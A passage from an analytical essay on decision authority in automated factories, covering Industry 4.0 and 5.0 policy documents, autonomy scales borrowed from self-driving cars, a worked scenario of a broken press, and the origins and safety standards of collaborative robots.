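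The standards bodies give people a more active part. DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap Industrie 4.0* (2020) describes the human primarily as the developer and the user "who controls and monitors the running processes" and intervenes if necessary, which puts the user on the loop. DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap Industrie 4.0 (Version 5)* (2023) adds that machines should make people's work easier or free them for more important things, and should not replace them. This is a statement of intent that an engineer couldn't test a machine against.

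DIN and DKE are more specific in their chapter on work. They warn that a badly designed system can turn a person into technology's assistant, left with the monotonous and undemanding remnants of a job, which is close to what Bainbridge described in 1983. They rank the criteria for good work in four steps. People must be able to do the work, it must not harm them, it must not overload or underload them, and at the top it should help them learn and develop. Under their principles for designing tasks, workers should have a suitable degree of freedom over priorities, pace and approach, but the goal of the work isn't listed. Taylor had taken control of pace and approach away from his machinists.

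The roadmap illustrates this with a fictional worker who assembles cars. She wears an exoskeleton that supports her like a seat, works with a robot to position a dashboard, and can use data glasses to view instructions for the screws. The glasses also document each step and can record her suggestions for improvement. If the equipment fails, she must be able to finish the assembly without it so that the line keeps moving. This requirement is sound, but Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without practice applies here.

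DIN and DKE also note that component makers often don't know where customers will use their products, so consulting the workers who will eventually use them doesn't seem feasible, even though standards for user participation have existed for years. The ergonomic standards also lack specific instructions for implementing them, so each company has to work these out for itself. The employer, and perhaps the works council, then determines how much an assembler decides.

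Autonomy has meanwhile become an official aim of the programme, but in a different sense. The three fields of action in the Plattform's vision for 2030, as DIN and DKE summarise it, are autonomy, interoperability and sustainability. Kagermann and Wahlster discuss autonomy as "sovereignty". They want self-determination "at all levels", but their examples are a company's freedom to choose its technology, its business partners and where it stores its data. According to VDE's *Fifth edition of the Standardization Roadmap Industrie 4.0* (2023), the standards programme now focuses on interoperability, sovereignty, and environmental and social sustainability. A company could gain all the sovereignty in these plans while its assemblers still followed the instructions in their glasses step by step. The Plattform's scientific advisers, now called the Research Council, gave work a more visible place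 in their 2019 agenda, where "work and society" is one of four fields, alongside scenarios for creating value, technological trends, and methods and tools.

### Levels borrowed from cars

Industry borrowed its way of describing the autonomy of machines from self-driving cars. The usual scale for cars runs from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car needs no driver. *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, by Wiese of ABB, a large maker of robots and control systems, applies this scale to industrial plants. It takes its definitions for cars from the US road safety agency. *Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Automation* (2021), a white paper from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, uses a similar scale drawn up by Plattform Industrie 4.0.

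| Level | The driver of a car | The operators of a plant, according to Wiese | People in industry, according to ZVEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does all the driving | Control everything, as when they start up a plant | Have full control, with no assistance |
| 1 | Drives, with some help in either steering or controlling speed | Run a plant in which control loops hold single variables at a set value | Make all decisions and have full responsibility |
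| 2 | Pays full attention while the car steers and controls its speed | Watch from the control room and step in after an alarm | Have full responsibility and set some of the goals |
| 3 | Must be ready to take over when the car asks | Keep continuous production going with a handful of service staff | Confirm the solutions that the system recommends |
| 4 | Need not pay attention in certain circumstances | Have no such technology yet in most industries | Can supervise, or intervene in an emergency |
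| 5 | Is only a passenger | No example | Need not be present |

Wiese puts today's plants between levels 2 and 3, but his examples don't quite match the definitions for cars. A driver at level 2 has to watch the road constantly. An operator who steps in only after an alarm is more like a driver at level 3, who takes over when the car signals. His example of level 3 describes how many people are on site, which doesn't determine what they decide. Three service technicians might be allowed to shut down the whole plant, or they might only change filters.

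In ZVEI's version, people have full responsibility at levels 1 and 2, but responsibility isn't mentioned from level 3 upwards. At level 3, a person still confirms solutions, much like the operator at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but ZVEI's scale doesn't specify whether that person is also responsible for a bad solution. ZVEI distinguishes levels of autonomy from levels of automation because its scale assumes the use of AI, and automation may result at any level.

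A plant can also have several levels at once. Wiese separates the engineering of a plant from its operation and from the control of its equipment. In engineering, software could suggest the device settings that most engineers worldwide have chosen in similar conditions, and the local engineer could accept them or keep the defaults. At a higher level, the plant would change its own configuration, such as between summer and winter. In operation, a fully autonomous system would recognise a kind of fault it had never encountered and set up new alarms for it. If operators step in only after an alarm, a system that configures the alarms also determines when they get involved.

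Wiese expects control to cause the most controversy. A conventional control loop always gives the same response to the same reading, whereas a machine-learning system gives a probable answer. He argues that a plant with thousands of interacting loops may not be fully predictable either, and that a probabilistic response of 80% today might soon reach 99%. If 99% is the share of adjustments that are correct, a plant making 1,000 an hour would still get ten of them wrong. Someone has to judge whether that is acceptable, given what the adjustments do, before the system goes into service.

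SmartFactoryKL, a non-profit association in Kaiserslautern that builds demonstration factories, deliberately stops below the top of the scale. Its chairman, Martin Ruskowski, writes in the foreword to the association's *Production Level 4* that the word "autonomous" has "a bitter aftertaste" because people associate it with deserted factories. Under Production Level 4, the association's alternative, machines take over more of the routine work, exchange data about the next production step and make some decisions independently. A person on site remains "the final authority". This person understands every process and can follow, and intervene in, any decision a machine makes.

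This is the clearest commitment to human authority in any of these documents, but level 4 is an odd name for it, because on the scale for cars, level 4 is where the driver may stop paying attention. SmartFactoryKL's operator has to be able to follow every decision at all times, which is more than drivers do even at level 2. The association relies on software that presents the machines' data and reasons in a form people can understand. That would help with a single decision, but it wouldn't give the operator more time or answer Bainbridge's objection to asking people to check a faster machine. The operator might review only a sample of decisions, or only the costly ones, and would then have final authority over only the decisions they had time to review.

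SmartFactoryKL also justifies the human role with abilities it says robots can never have, such as empathy, creativity and the concepts of space and time. Like the Fitts list, this justification depends on what machines can't do, and Kagermann and Wahlster report that driverless forklifts already use AI to map a factory and locate themselves in it. An employer or a law could also give people the final decision because they have to live with the results, a reason that doesn't depend on the state of robotics.

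The comparison with cars leaves out much of what people decide in a factory. Even at level 5, a passenger tells the car where to go, and the scale takes that choice for granted. In a factory, people argue about what to make, for whom, how fast, and what burden to place on the workers. A driver can also take the wheel without permission, while an operator who is able to stop a line may have to ask a manager first because she is an employee. The scale measures whether she has to pay attention, but not whether she has any authority.

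A self-driving car in difficulty can often pull over and wait, but a glass furnace that goes cold may be ruined, so stopping or handing over to a person isn't always a safe last resort in a factory. Numbering the levels also makes a factory without people look like the goal, so a company that stays at level 3 because its workers learn more there can seem to have fallen behind.

### The failed press in a smart factory

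The factory with the broken press still has 48 hours to deliver its 200 parts. In the version Kagermann and colleagues imagined, the press would connect itself to an online platform and search for a suitable expert to repair it. The technician would still make the repair, but the decision to call her would be automated.

The urgent order and the other customer's order both need the second press. In a marketplace of the kind Kagermann and Wahlster describe, each order might bid for time on the machine, up to the amount it would cost to go without. The urgent order would otherwise need €3,000 of overtime, while the other would only incur a €1,200 penalty for late delivery, so the urgent order gets the press and the other customer waits. Whoever entered these figures has largely decided the outcome, as with the fixed scheduling program, even though the orders appear to organise themselves.

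In one of the working group's examples, a supplier suddenly fails, and software simulates the alternatives, with their costs, transport and environmental effects, so that the company can pick the best. The working group doesn't specify whether a buyer or the software makes the choice. ZVEI goes further and sees a use for AI in selecting suppliers and negotiating with them automatically.

The six questions have different answers depending on which side of the working group's warning the factory is on.

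| Question | System set up to dictate | System set up to inform |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Managers, through delivery dates and bidding limits | Managers, and the planner can question the limits |
| Who plans? | The software | The software, and the planner can add options |
| Who chooses? | The software, by the highest bid | The planner, who sees the bids and the reasons for them |
| Who executes? | The crew, step by step as the screen instructs | The crew, who choose their own method |
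| Who monitors and can override? | The software monitors the crew, and a supervisor can stop it in an emergency | The planner and the crew, who can see the same data |
| Who answers for the result? | The company, to its customers; inside the company, whoever the log points to | The company, to its customers; inside the company, the planner |

The machines and most of the software could be identical in both columns. With 48 hours, the planner has time to look at the bids, remember the complaint from March and overrule the result. If the press had jammed for 40 seconds, the software would have rerouted the parts before she could open the file. A factory can't put every decision to a person in time, so even a well-meaning company has to choose which ones are slow or important enough to put to a person.

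Kagermann and colleagues warned that when autonomous systems work together in a network, it may be almost impossible to establish who performed a particular action, and therefore who is responsible for the result. A company that uses such systems is already liable to outsiders for the safety of its plant and products. The working group advised partners in a network to divide responsibility among themselves by contract and to keep precise records of each production step, with digital signatures for people and devices.

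Such records can also be used to monitor the crew, since a log of who released the parts and when can show how fast each person worked. The working group expected some assistance systems to record employees' location, vital signs and quality of work, and saw this as a possible threat to employees' right to control their own data. It proposed model company agreements to give employers and works councils a starting point for negotiating what the systems may record.

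## Does Industry 5.0 give workers more say, or only more protection?

The German working group of 2013 left scientists and managers to choose whether smart factories would be used to direct workers or to inform them. The European Commission's *Industry 5.0* (2021) argued that workers' needs should guide that choice. As a policy brief, it is not binding, but most later writing on Industry 5.0 starts from it.

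Industry 5.0 aims to make industry human-centric, sustainable and resilient. A human-centric industry starts from people's needs and interests. A sustainable one uses less energy and recycles more, and a resilient one can keep producing vital goods through a shock such as the Covid-19 pandemic. The European Commission wanted companies to serve employees, customers, society and the environment as well as shareholders.

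The Commission presented Industry 5.0 as something that "complements and extends" Industry 4.0, not as a successor or an alternative. Industry 5.0 therefore keeps the sensors, digital twins and AI but changes their purpose. The Commission accepted that Industry 4.0 had begun with principles of social fairness and sustainability, but thought that after ten years it had come to focus more on efficiency and flexibility.

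The principle behind the human-centric aim is that "technology serves people, rather than the other way around". "Serves" can mean two things here. A factory could serve its workers by doing what they want, as a saw serves a carpenter, or it could serve them without letting them run it, as a hospital serves its patients.

### Beneficiary, co-designer or decision-maker

Researchers rarely explain which sense of "human-centred" they mean. In *Defining Human-centredness*, Mattsson, Thylén and Stahre (2026) reviewed 72 papers on Industry 4.0 or 5.0, found by searching for "human-centred", or a variant of it, within ten words of a form of "define". Even so, 60 of the 72 gave no definition. One of the definitions they found covers any production system that supports "humans, machines, and software" in joining the virtual and physical worlds, which would include most of Industry 4.0.

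The word can refer to at least three roles for a worker. A beneficiary is better off because of the technology, for instance because she is safer or less tired. A co-designer helps shape the technology before the company uses it. A decision-maker has a decision right, so her choice takes effect even if her manager prefers another.

A packing bench that adjusts its height and speed to the worker using it could involve her in three roles. She is a beneficiary if it spares her back. She is also a co-designer if she tested prototypes and the engineers changed the controls because of her comments. She is a decision-maker only if she can set the speed herself and nobody may change it back without her agreement. None of these roles guarantees the others. For example, a crew that sets its own pace may choose one that injures their backs.

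Most of what the 2021 brief promises workers falls under the first role.

| Role | What the Commission proposed in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Robots take over dangerous and repetitive tasks; technology guides and trains the worker; wearable devices warn her, and her doctor, of health problems; the employer invests in her skills; her privacy and dignity are safe |
| Co-designer | Workers take a close part in designing and introducing new technology, including robots and AI; they take part in every step of the digital transition; they help to design their own training |
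| Decision-maker | Workers keep their autonomy; in one research project, they have more influence over the production process |

The benefits would be substantial if companies delivered them. The Commission counted 3.3 million non-fatal accidents and more than 3,500 deaths at work in the EU in 2017, and noted that the three sectors with the most accidents have many dangerous tasks that would be fairly easy to automate. If a robot feeds the press and a worker keeps her hand as a result, she has gained something important even if nobody consulted her.

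Guidance from technology is a more doubtful benefit. The Commission's example of fitting production to the worker is using technology "to guide and train him/her", and it expected AI and augmented reality to guide people through specialised tasks that would otherwise require expertise. It hoped this would open jobs to people with reduced mental abilities, some of whom would otherwise have no job. Taylor's slide rule and instruction cards also let people without a trade do skilled work, and Taylor valued these tools partly because such people were cheaper to employ. A worker who relies on a headset for expertise is easier to replace, which weakens her position in bargaining over anything else.

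The Commission also wanted employers to think of workers as an investment instead of a cost, which should make them more willing to pay for training. But under either view, the employer judges whether a worker is worth the money and can stop investing in one who doesn't bring a return.

The Commission supports co-design more firmly, describing it as necessary for making technology fit workers. Its example was Factory2Fit, an EU-funded project in which workers used a virtual model of a factory to test and develop ideas in joint design sessions. Workers got more influence over the production process and, as a result, more responsibility. The Commission said the first results suggested that both productivity and well-being improved, but it gave no figures. The project also built a dashboard that shows each worker feedback on her achievements and well-being. The Commission didn't say whether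 her supervisor can see it too, which would make a great difference.

The Commission didn't follow its own advice very closely when it designed Industry 5.0. It drew the concept from existing literature, social trends, EU policy and earlier research projects. It then discussed the concept with people from research and technology organisations and funding agencies in two online workshops in July 2020. The workshops focused mainly on enabling technologies. "Social partners", the EU's term for employers' associations and unions, come up once in the main text, in a list of next steps, as people who should become more aware of the concept. Works councils and collective bargaining don't come up.

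The Commission listed autonomy among the workers' rights that new technology must not endanger, but didn't connect it to any particular decision that workers could make, such as how fast to work or when to stop a machine. Its most specific demand is that every worker must be able to get an explanation of an algorithmic decision, and to give feedback if a tool has undermined her dignity. This assumes that algorithms make decisions about workers. If a program gives an assembler four night shifts in a row, she can ask why and complain, but the Commission didn't say that anybody has to change the schedule. An explanation could still help her a good deal, because she can't contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it. But the right to contest it has to come from somewhere else, such as a contract, a law or a works council.

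On paper, then, the 2021 brief offers workers much more protection, a voice in design and very few new decision rights.

### An operator plus a device

To illustrate the worker's new role, the Commission used a typology called "Operator 4.0", which Romero, Stahre and colleagues had published in 2016. It was meant to show how technology could extend what workers can do instead of replacing them with robots. Each of its eight types pairs an operator with a technology.

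| Type | Operator plus |
|---|---|
| Super-strength operator | An exoskeleton, a wearable frame that supports the body |
| Augmented operator | Augmented reality, which lays digital information over what she sees |
| Virtual operator | Virtual reality |
| Healthy operator | A wearable tracker |
| Smarter operator | An intelligent personal assistant |
| Collaborative operator | A collaborative robot |
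| Social operator | Social networks |
| Analytical operator | Big-data analytics |

The plus sign implies that the device adds to the operator without changing her. An exoskeleton comes close to this, since it takes some of the weight of a dashboard while the fitter still decides where to put her hands. But data glasses that show mandatory instructions for each step add information and take away choices, which may narrow her job. A health tracker adds knowledge about the operator, and who benefits depends on who can read the data.

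The formula also defines workers by their equipment, not their authority. For example, no type combines an operator with the right to refuse a job. The cord at the NUMMI car plant was cheap and simple, and it mattered because workers were allowed to stop the line with it. The typology also has little room for groups. The self-organised coal crews in Durham differed from their neighbours in how they shared out the work, a difference that no device would show.

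The typology is an odd illustration for Industry 5.0. The Commission rejected the habit of taking a new technology and looking for uses for it, but the eight types correspond to eight technologies that were already attracting interest in 2016. A later white paper on human-centred factories, which the Commission also cited, proposed five categories instead. One of them, the "one-of-a-kind operator", was new and starts from the worker rather than a technology, because the workplace takes account of the worker's characteristics and preferences.

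The typology fits the old picture of work, in which a person decides and a tool executes, because every device on the list is supposed to extend an operator who remains in charge. The personal assistant fits least well. It is a tool if it only looks up a torque setting, but if it plans the operator's morning, the operator may be the one carrying out the assistant's plan.

### From a policy brief to a policy

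A year after the brief, an expert group that advises the Commission on research and innovation took a more radical position. Dixson-Declève, Balland and colleagues (2022), in *Industry 5.0*, called Industry 4.0 "not fit for purpose" in a climate crisis and wanted the new vision to "supersede" it, whereas the Commission had said the two were complementary. They weren't entirely consistent, because they also described Industry 5.0 as placing the Industry 4.0 approach in a broader context. In their view, Industry 4.0 was made for companies that minimise costs and maximise shareholder profits, and better technology wouldn't change that.

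They also criticised governments for weakening collective bargaining during the last economic crisis, and called for social dialogue at company, sector, regional and national level. They wrote that unions must make sure workers help to shape the green economy rather than have it "handed down from above". These demands go further on workers' power than anything in the 2021 brief, because a collective agreement can bind an employer.

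On workplace technology, however, Dixson-Declève and colleagues wrote that Industry 5.0 "empowers workers through the use of digital devices". A tablet can show an assembler why a delivery is late without giving her the authority to do anything about it. Their action plan names the parties responsible for each measure, including governments, companies, investors and non-governmental organisations. It doesn't name workers or unions, though they might count as civil society or "stakeholders".

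The European Commission's *ERA Industrial Technologies Roadmap on Human-Centric Research and Innovation* (2024) defines human-centricity as a framework that puts people's needs, characteristics, motivation and experiences at the centre of designing and introducing technology and organising work. The goals include well-being, skills and better working conditions, as well as preserving people's "autonomy and control". The Commission admitted that none of the documents it had examined precisely defined the possible effects of human-centricity or provided a way to measure them.

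Industry 5.0's main method is human-centred design, which comes from an international standard for making interactive systems usable. Designers study the users, work out what they need, build something, test it with them, and repeat this until it meets the requirements. In the Commission's account, top managers set the vision and strategy, project managers bring the method into their projects, experts apply it, and workers are the users. This can produce much better equipment, but equipment can be very usable without giving workers any authority, as when a screen is easy to read but only displays orders.

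Some of the technologies on the Commission's list show the same gap. The list includes systems that recognise a worker's intentions, and "persuasive interfaces towards optimisation on the shopfloor", which try to change what their users do. The Commission called these technologies human-centric only in the sense that they have the potential to help people. But if the company chooses what to optimise, the worker has to adapt.

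The roadmap also calls for employees to take an active part in "high-level decision-making", which is a claim to decision rights, but only about a quarter of the 147 manufacturers in the Commission's survey gave employees a large direct part in decisions. The Commission listed conflicting interests among the obstacles and said the resulting resistance was often due to a lack of awareness of what human-centric design can do. That will sometimes be true, but if a faster line earns the company money and hurts an assembler's wrists, both sides may understand the situation well. They then need a way to settle the conflict, which more information about design won't provide.

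The European Commission's *Industry 5.0* page still puts the "wellbeing, skills, and empowerment of workers" at the centre of production. It also links the concept to the Commission's priorities for 2024 to 2029, which include competitiveness and defence. A "community of practice" with more than 350 members, including companies, public authorities, universities and social partners, has shared experience since November 2023. At its March 2026 meeting, members saw a prototype of a self-assessment tool for organisations, based on the three aims. The only funding opportunity on the page pays for independent experts, who monitor industrial research projects and may also advise on Industry 5.0, among other subjects.

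The argument for human-centricity has become more commercial. In *Human-Centric Manufacturing* (2026), the European manufacturing research association EFFRA calls human-centricity a "strategic lever for competitiveness". Around 1990, the Commission's forecasters made a similar case for skilled work. This argument is probably the most likely to persuade a board of directors, but it supports a worker's right to decide only where that right is profitable. The EU also continues to fund research projects that treat workers mainly as beneficiaries. MANUFACTOR, which the EU's project database describes in *Human-centric augmentation for advanced manufacturing*, combines AI agents and sensors with "human digital twins", software models of people, partly to reduce strain and injuries.

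Japan's Society 5.0, sometimes confused with Industry 5.0, is broader because it also covers health care and the home, but it has less to do with authority at work. Keidanren, the country's main business federation, presented it in 2016, and the government then adopted it. The number refers to stages of society rather than industrial revolutions. The first four stages were hunting and gathering, farming, industry and information, and in the fifth, people use AI, robots and connected devices throughout daily life. The European Commission summarised the purpose as "the benefit and convenience of each citizen" more than economic advantage. The concept describes how citizens benefit, for example by getting medicine by drone, but does not specify what warehouse workers may decide.

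### The quarrel over the name

The founders of Industry 4.0 objected to the new term, though not to its content. In *The fourth industrial revolution and "Industry 5.0"*, a joint statement that acatech (2024) announced in April, the Research Council Industrie 4.0 and Plattform Industrie 4.0 called the term unnecessary and unhelpful. They wrote that human-centricity and benefits to society had been "the most important goals of Industrie 4.0 from the outset". They also thought that the number 5.0 falsely suggests the fourth industrial revolution is over and could confuse companies and international partners still working on it.

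Wolfgang Wahlster, who says he coined the term "Industrie 4.0" in December 2010, argues in acatech's *3 questions for Wolfgang Wahlster* (2024) that the term's flexibility is an advantage. It now covers things nobody had in mind at the time, such as production planning with generative AI, and he thinks the concept can keep taking in new ideas until it has reached all its goals. One goal he says it hasn't reached is dividing tasks fairly within a team of people and robots as the situation changes.

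The critics have a good case on the history. The 2013 report had a chapter on work and a trade unionist among its core authors, and the article that introduced Operator 4.0 already had "human-centric" in its subtitle. It is harder to accept that human-centricity was the most important goal, because Kagermann and Wahlster themselves recalled an economic motive. The joint statement also describes how engineers must first create a technical foundation and international standards, which then become the basis for workers' skills and support. By the time workers are involved, standards may already fix many of the choices that affect them.

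Defenders of the new term reply that it supplies values Industry 4.0 lacked. According to Leuze Verlag's *Industry 5.0*, an article in the German trade press, the Commission thought Industry 4.0 lacked normative direction, above all on sustainability. Farivar, Klarin and Kanani-moghadam (2026), in *Industry 5.0*, consider the new concept a distinct, value-driven paradigm, and complain that most reviews list its pillars without explaining how they affect one another. They ask whether human-centricity is one pillar among several or governs the others. In their model, it is one of two inputs, along with the adoption of technology such as AI. The outputs are economic, environmental and social sustainability. The model gives human-centricity a prominent place but doesn't settle what should happen when the two inputs conflict.

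The Commission never called Industry 5.0 a successor to Industry 4.0, but readers will naturally assume from the numbering that it is one. The expert group's wish to "supersede" Industry 4.0 confirmed the critics' fears.

IndustriAll Europe, which represents industrial trade unions, welcomed Industry 5.0 in *From Industry 4.0 to Industry 5.0* (2024) because the concept aims to put workers "in control of machines (and not vice versa)". This goes further than the European Commission's principle that technology should serve people. The federation connected the concept to industrial democracy, in which workers and local communities have a recognised part in company decisions. It also warned that further digitisation could increase surveillance and reduce the autonomy of workers who have to follow instructions from digital systems.

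IndustriAll Europe thought that Industry 5.0 might remain an academic concept unless companies changed how they were governed. It left questions open, including what Industry 5.0 looks like in a workplace and how workers will benefit from it. Its one company example does little to answer them. The federation praised Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, for using robots that improve safety and save energy, partly because robots need little light or heating. Supporters of unmanned factories in the 1980s also liked robots for needing little light or heating.

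### Cost, and the power to refuse

Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen, a German sociologist of work who took part in the debate on Industry 4.0 for many years, thinks both camps have overlooked something. *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2026) first describes how they differ. In Industry 4.0, work is the dependent variable, meaning it changes in response to technology. Companies digitise, then ask what good jobs the new systems allow. In Industry 5.0, people first decide what good work requires, and technology has to follow.

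This is fairer to Industry 4.0 than the usual contrast between a technical and a human vision, and he rejects the view that the German programme was mainly about technology. It also shows how demanding Industry 5.0 would be if taken literally. A company would have to describe the jobs it wants before looking at machines, and then turn down a profitable machine that didn't fit those jobs, so somebody would need the right to refuse it.

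Both concepts draw on socio-technical design. Hirsch-Kreinsen values it as a way to find alternatives, but considers it "voluntaristic", meaning that it treats good work as something people can simply choose to design. He thinks the approach focuses on the immediate work process and neglects the structural conditions around it.

Cost is one of these conditions. Better-designed work tends to pay off eventually, but at first it brings expenses and risks that are hard to calculate, and many small companies can't afford to wait. Another is the type of work, because packing boxes in a warehouse, assembling machines and supervising a chemical plant leave different amounts of room for redesign. A third is national institutions. Works councils in German-speaking countries have extensive rights over how companies design jobs, but employees in many other EU countries don't have such rights, so "human-centric"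 may mean different things in different countries.

Much of his argument concerns power, though he doesn't call it that. He reports that many works councils have come to see digital technology as a way to cut jobs, and resist it. Unions have turned from the design of work to saving factories. As one union representative put it, "the hut is burning". Workers who fear losing their jobs are in a poor position to demand a say in how they do them. He expects both Industry 4.0 and Industry 5.0 to lose political importance as governments and companies concentrate on the economic crisis and on AI. His essay draws on selected studies and his own experience, so this forecast is an informed judgement rather than a measured trend.

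His criticism doesn't apply equally to every document. The Commission considered cost in 2021. It warned that companies which invested early might temporarily lose ground to those that didn't, but argued that doing nothing would be riskier in the long run. It gave no figures, however, and its remedy was to time and coordinate the investments well, which is difficult for a small supplier to do alone. The expert group of 2022 wrote at length about the priority companies give to shareholders, and briefly about collective bargaining, so it didn't ignore power, though little of this reached the action plan. The example of the Durham miners suggests that people in a workplace sometimes have a choice, whatever the conditions around them.

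Hirsch-Kreinsen argues that not all workers want more responsibility. In his research, low-skilled employees in areas such as logistics often preferred familiar, predictable routines because they found them less stressful, and some workforces have rejected group work. He asks who the "human" in human-centred work is supposed to be.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to design richer jobs on workers' behalf, but less so for giving workers decision rights, because a crew with the right to organise its own work can choose a routine. A manager who imposes group work on people for their own good treats them as beneficiaries, however much autonomy their new jobs include. Workers' preference for routine may also depend on what they expect to get in return, since more responsibility at the same pay and speed is unattractive.

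### The failed press, with the crew in mind

The 200 parts are still due in 48 hours, and one of the two presses is still broken. Because Industry 5.0 aims for resilience, the factory might already have an arrangement that makes the failure less serious, such as a standing agreement with another workshop. Without one, the options are the same as before: pay €3,000 for overtime, pay an outside supplier €4,500, or delay another customer's order and pay a €1,200 penalty.

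Under human-centricity, the crew's well-being now counts too, but how it counts depends on which of the three roles the company gives them.

| Question | Crew as beneficiaries | Crew as co-designers | Crew as decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Managers, who add a limit on fatigue | Managers, with limits they worked out with the crew last year | Managers set the delivery date; they and the crew's representatives agree on the limits |
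| Who plans? | The software | The software, with rules the crew helped to write | The planner and the crew, using the software's figures |
| Who chooses? | The software, or a manager | The software, by those rules | The planner decides what to spend; the crew decides whether to work overtime |
| Who executes? | The crew, guided by a screen | The crew, guided by a screen they helped to test | The crew, in the way they think best |
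| Who monitors and can override? | The software monitors fatigue, and a manager can override it | A manager; the crew can ask for new rules next time | The crew can stop work they consider unsafe; the planner can switch to another option |
| Who answers for the result? | The company | The company, though a manager may point to the crew's rules | The company, to its customers; the crew, for the shifts they agreed to |

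If the software treats the crew as beneficiaries, it might measure their fatigue with wristbands and take a press operator off the overtime list because she slept badly. She may be grateful, or she may have been counting on the money. She can see why she was left out, as the Commission demanded, but she had no say in deciding what was good for her.

When the crew help design the software, it follows a rule they proposed: volunteers come first, and nobody works two late shifts in a row. The rule is better because they know what a late shift is like. But they wrote it when both presses were running. Tonight the only volunteer who can set up the second press worked late yesterday, so the software excludes her. The crew's influence ended when the company approved the rules, and a manager has to decide whether to make an exception.

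If the crew are decision-makers, the planner has to ask them. They might agree to stay in return for Monday morning off, or suggest a split delivery, as the AI agent did. If they refuse and the planner is unwilling to upset the other customer, she has to use the outside supplier, and the crew's right to refuse has cost the company €1,500.

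## Who leads when a person and a robot work side by side?

Someone who shares a bench with a robot faces small decisions all day, such as when to start the next part and how fast to go. The "collaborative operator" in the Commission's typology works with a cobot, a robot meant to work near people without a fence. The label doesn't specify whether she follows the robot's pace or the robot follows hers. With the earliest cobots, the person set the pace because the machine couldn't move without her.

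### A robot with no motor to drive it

Michael Peshkin and Edward Colgate, engineers at Northwestern University, invented the cobot during a project with General Motors that began in 1995. Conventional robots were too strong to let near people. *"Cobots" work with people* (Peshkin and Colgate, 1996) describes a machine that guides a person's movements but leaves all the pushing to the person.

The simplest version is a single upright wheel on a flat surface, with a handle above it. A computer steers the wheel, but no motor makes it roll. In open space, a sensor measures which way the person is pushing, and the computer turns the wheel to match, so the handle moves as freely as furniture on casters. When the person reaches a boundary defined in software, the computer points the wheel along it. The wheel rolls easily forwards but resists skidding sideways, so the boundary feels like a smooth,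 hard wall.

*Cobots* (Peshkin and Colgate, 1999) gives the steering rule for a curved path as ω = u/r, where u is the speed at which the wheel rolls, r is the radius of the curve at that point, and ω is how fast the computer has to steer the wheel. If a worker pushes at 0.5 metres per second around a curve with a radius of 2 metres, the computer steers the wheel at 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees, per second. If she stops pushing, u and ω both fall to zero, so she sets the pace even though the computer controls the direction.

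General Motors built a three-wheeled cobot for removing the doors from freshly painted car bodies. Workers had to move each door along a particular path to avoid scratches, which was hard to do by hand, so the cobot kept the door on that path. At other stages the worker controlled the door's position while the cobot controlled its angle, and when she crossed the walkway to the storage rack she controlled both. The computer could stop the work by pointing the three wheels in conflicting directions, but it could not start it.

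Peshkin and Colgate compared the software boundaries to a straightedge, which helps people draw a line faster and better than freehand. They called their approach "shared control of motion". A person drawing with a straightedge decides where to lay it, but on the door line an engineer had already set the boundaries in software. Peshkin and Colgate also expected cobots to guide workers in choosing where to pick up and put down a load. The computer would then select the place and the path, and the worker would supply the force, though the load would not move if she refused to push.

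### Powered arms and co-robots

Most machines now sold as cobots are powered arms. The Danish company Universal Robots, which sold its first one in 2008, did much to establish the type. Motors in the joints move the arm through a programmed sequence whether or not anyone touches it, and limits on speed and force protect people nearby. An operator can often teach the arm a task by pulling it through the positions by hand, which resembles using Peshkin and Colgate's device, but the program sets the pace once she presses start.

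The US National Science Foundation's *National Robotics Initiative (NRI)* (2011) offered $40 million to $50 million a year, together with three other federal agencies, for research on "co-robots" that would work beside people in places such as factories, hospitals and farms. A co-robot was to act "in direct support" of people, which suggests that the person leads. But it was also to be a "symbiotic" partner, with robot and human each contributing their relative strengths to "the planning and performance of a task". This role was more ambitious than that of Peshkin and Colgate's device, which had no part in planning. If planning is divided by relative strengths, as in the Fitts list, robots take on more of it as they improve.

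The National Science Foundation's *National Robotics Initiative 2.0* followed in 2017. *Working with Bounded Collaboration* (Cheon, Schneiders and Skov, 2022) quotes the initiative's definition of the ideal co-robot as "an adaptable partner" that improves the team's performance even when the robot's role, its teammates or the team's goals change. The definition doesn't specify who may change the goals. It also allows for teams made up only of robots.

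### Coexistence, cooperation and collaboration

Engineers classify these arrangements by how closely the person and the robot work together. Three terms describe most of them. In coexistence, a person and a robot work near each other on separate tasks. In cooperation, they do different steps of one job, usually in turn. In collaboration, they work on the same piece at the same time. Some classifications have four levels. Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues, for instance, place a level called "start and stop" between no collaboration and working at the same time in the same space.

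| Arrangement | What they share | Who sets the pace | Who sets the order of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Floor space | The person for her own task, the program for the robot's | Whoever plans each task |
| Cooperation | A job divided into steps | The slower of the two, unless a production target fixes the time for each piece | Usually the engineer who divided the job |
| Collaboration | The same piece at the same time | The person if the robot responds to her, the program if she has to keep up with it | Usually the engineer, unless the person can call for the next step |

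Suppose a fitter screws covers onto pump housings. If a robot drills other housings at the next bench, the two coexist, and she can take a break without affecting the robot's work. If the robot hands her the housings, they cooperate. When it delivers one every 40 seconds and she needs 50, either the robot stands idle or housings pile up beside her. Her supervisor might object to the delay, and any pressure to speed up would fall on her.

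In collaboration, a robot might hold a housing and turn it while a worker puts in the screws. If she triggers each turn with a foot pedal, she sets the pace, but if a timer triggers it, whoever set the timer does. The robot is the same and just as close to her in both cases, so closeness doesn't determine who leads. Cheon and colleagues found that most classifications consider timing, meaning whether the person and the robot work simultaneously or in sequence, but this wouldn't distinguish the pedal from the timer because they work simultaneously in both cases.

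The surrounding work also affects who leads. Cheon and colleagues recount a hospital study by Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi, in which two units used the same kind of autonomous delivery robot. Staff in the unit for mothers and newborns found it very helpful. In a medical unit, where the work was more urgent and interruptions did more harm, staff felt they were helping the robot.

### What the safety standards settle

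The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, in 2016. The specification described four ways to protect people who share a space with a moving robot.

| Method | How the robot behaves |
|---|---|
| Safety-rated monitored stop | It stands still while a person is in the shared space and resumes when she has left |
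| Hand guiding | It moves only as a person directs it with a hand-operated device |
| Speed and separation monitoring | It slows down or stops as a person approaches, so that it never touches her while moving |
| Power and force limiting | It may touch a person, but too gently to injure her |

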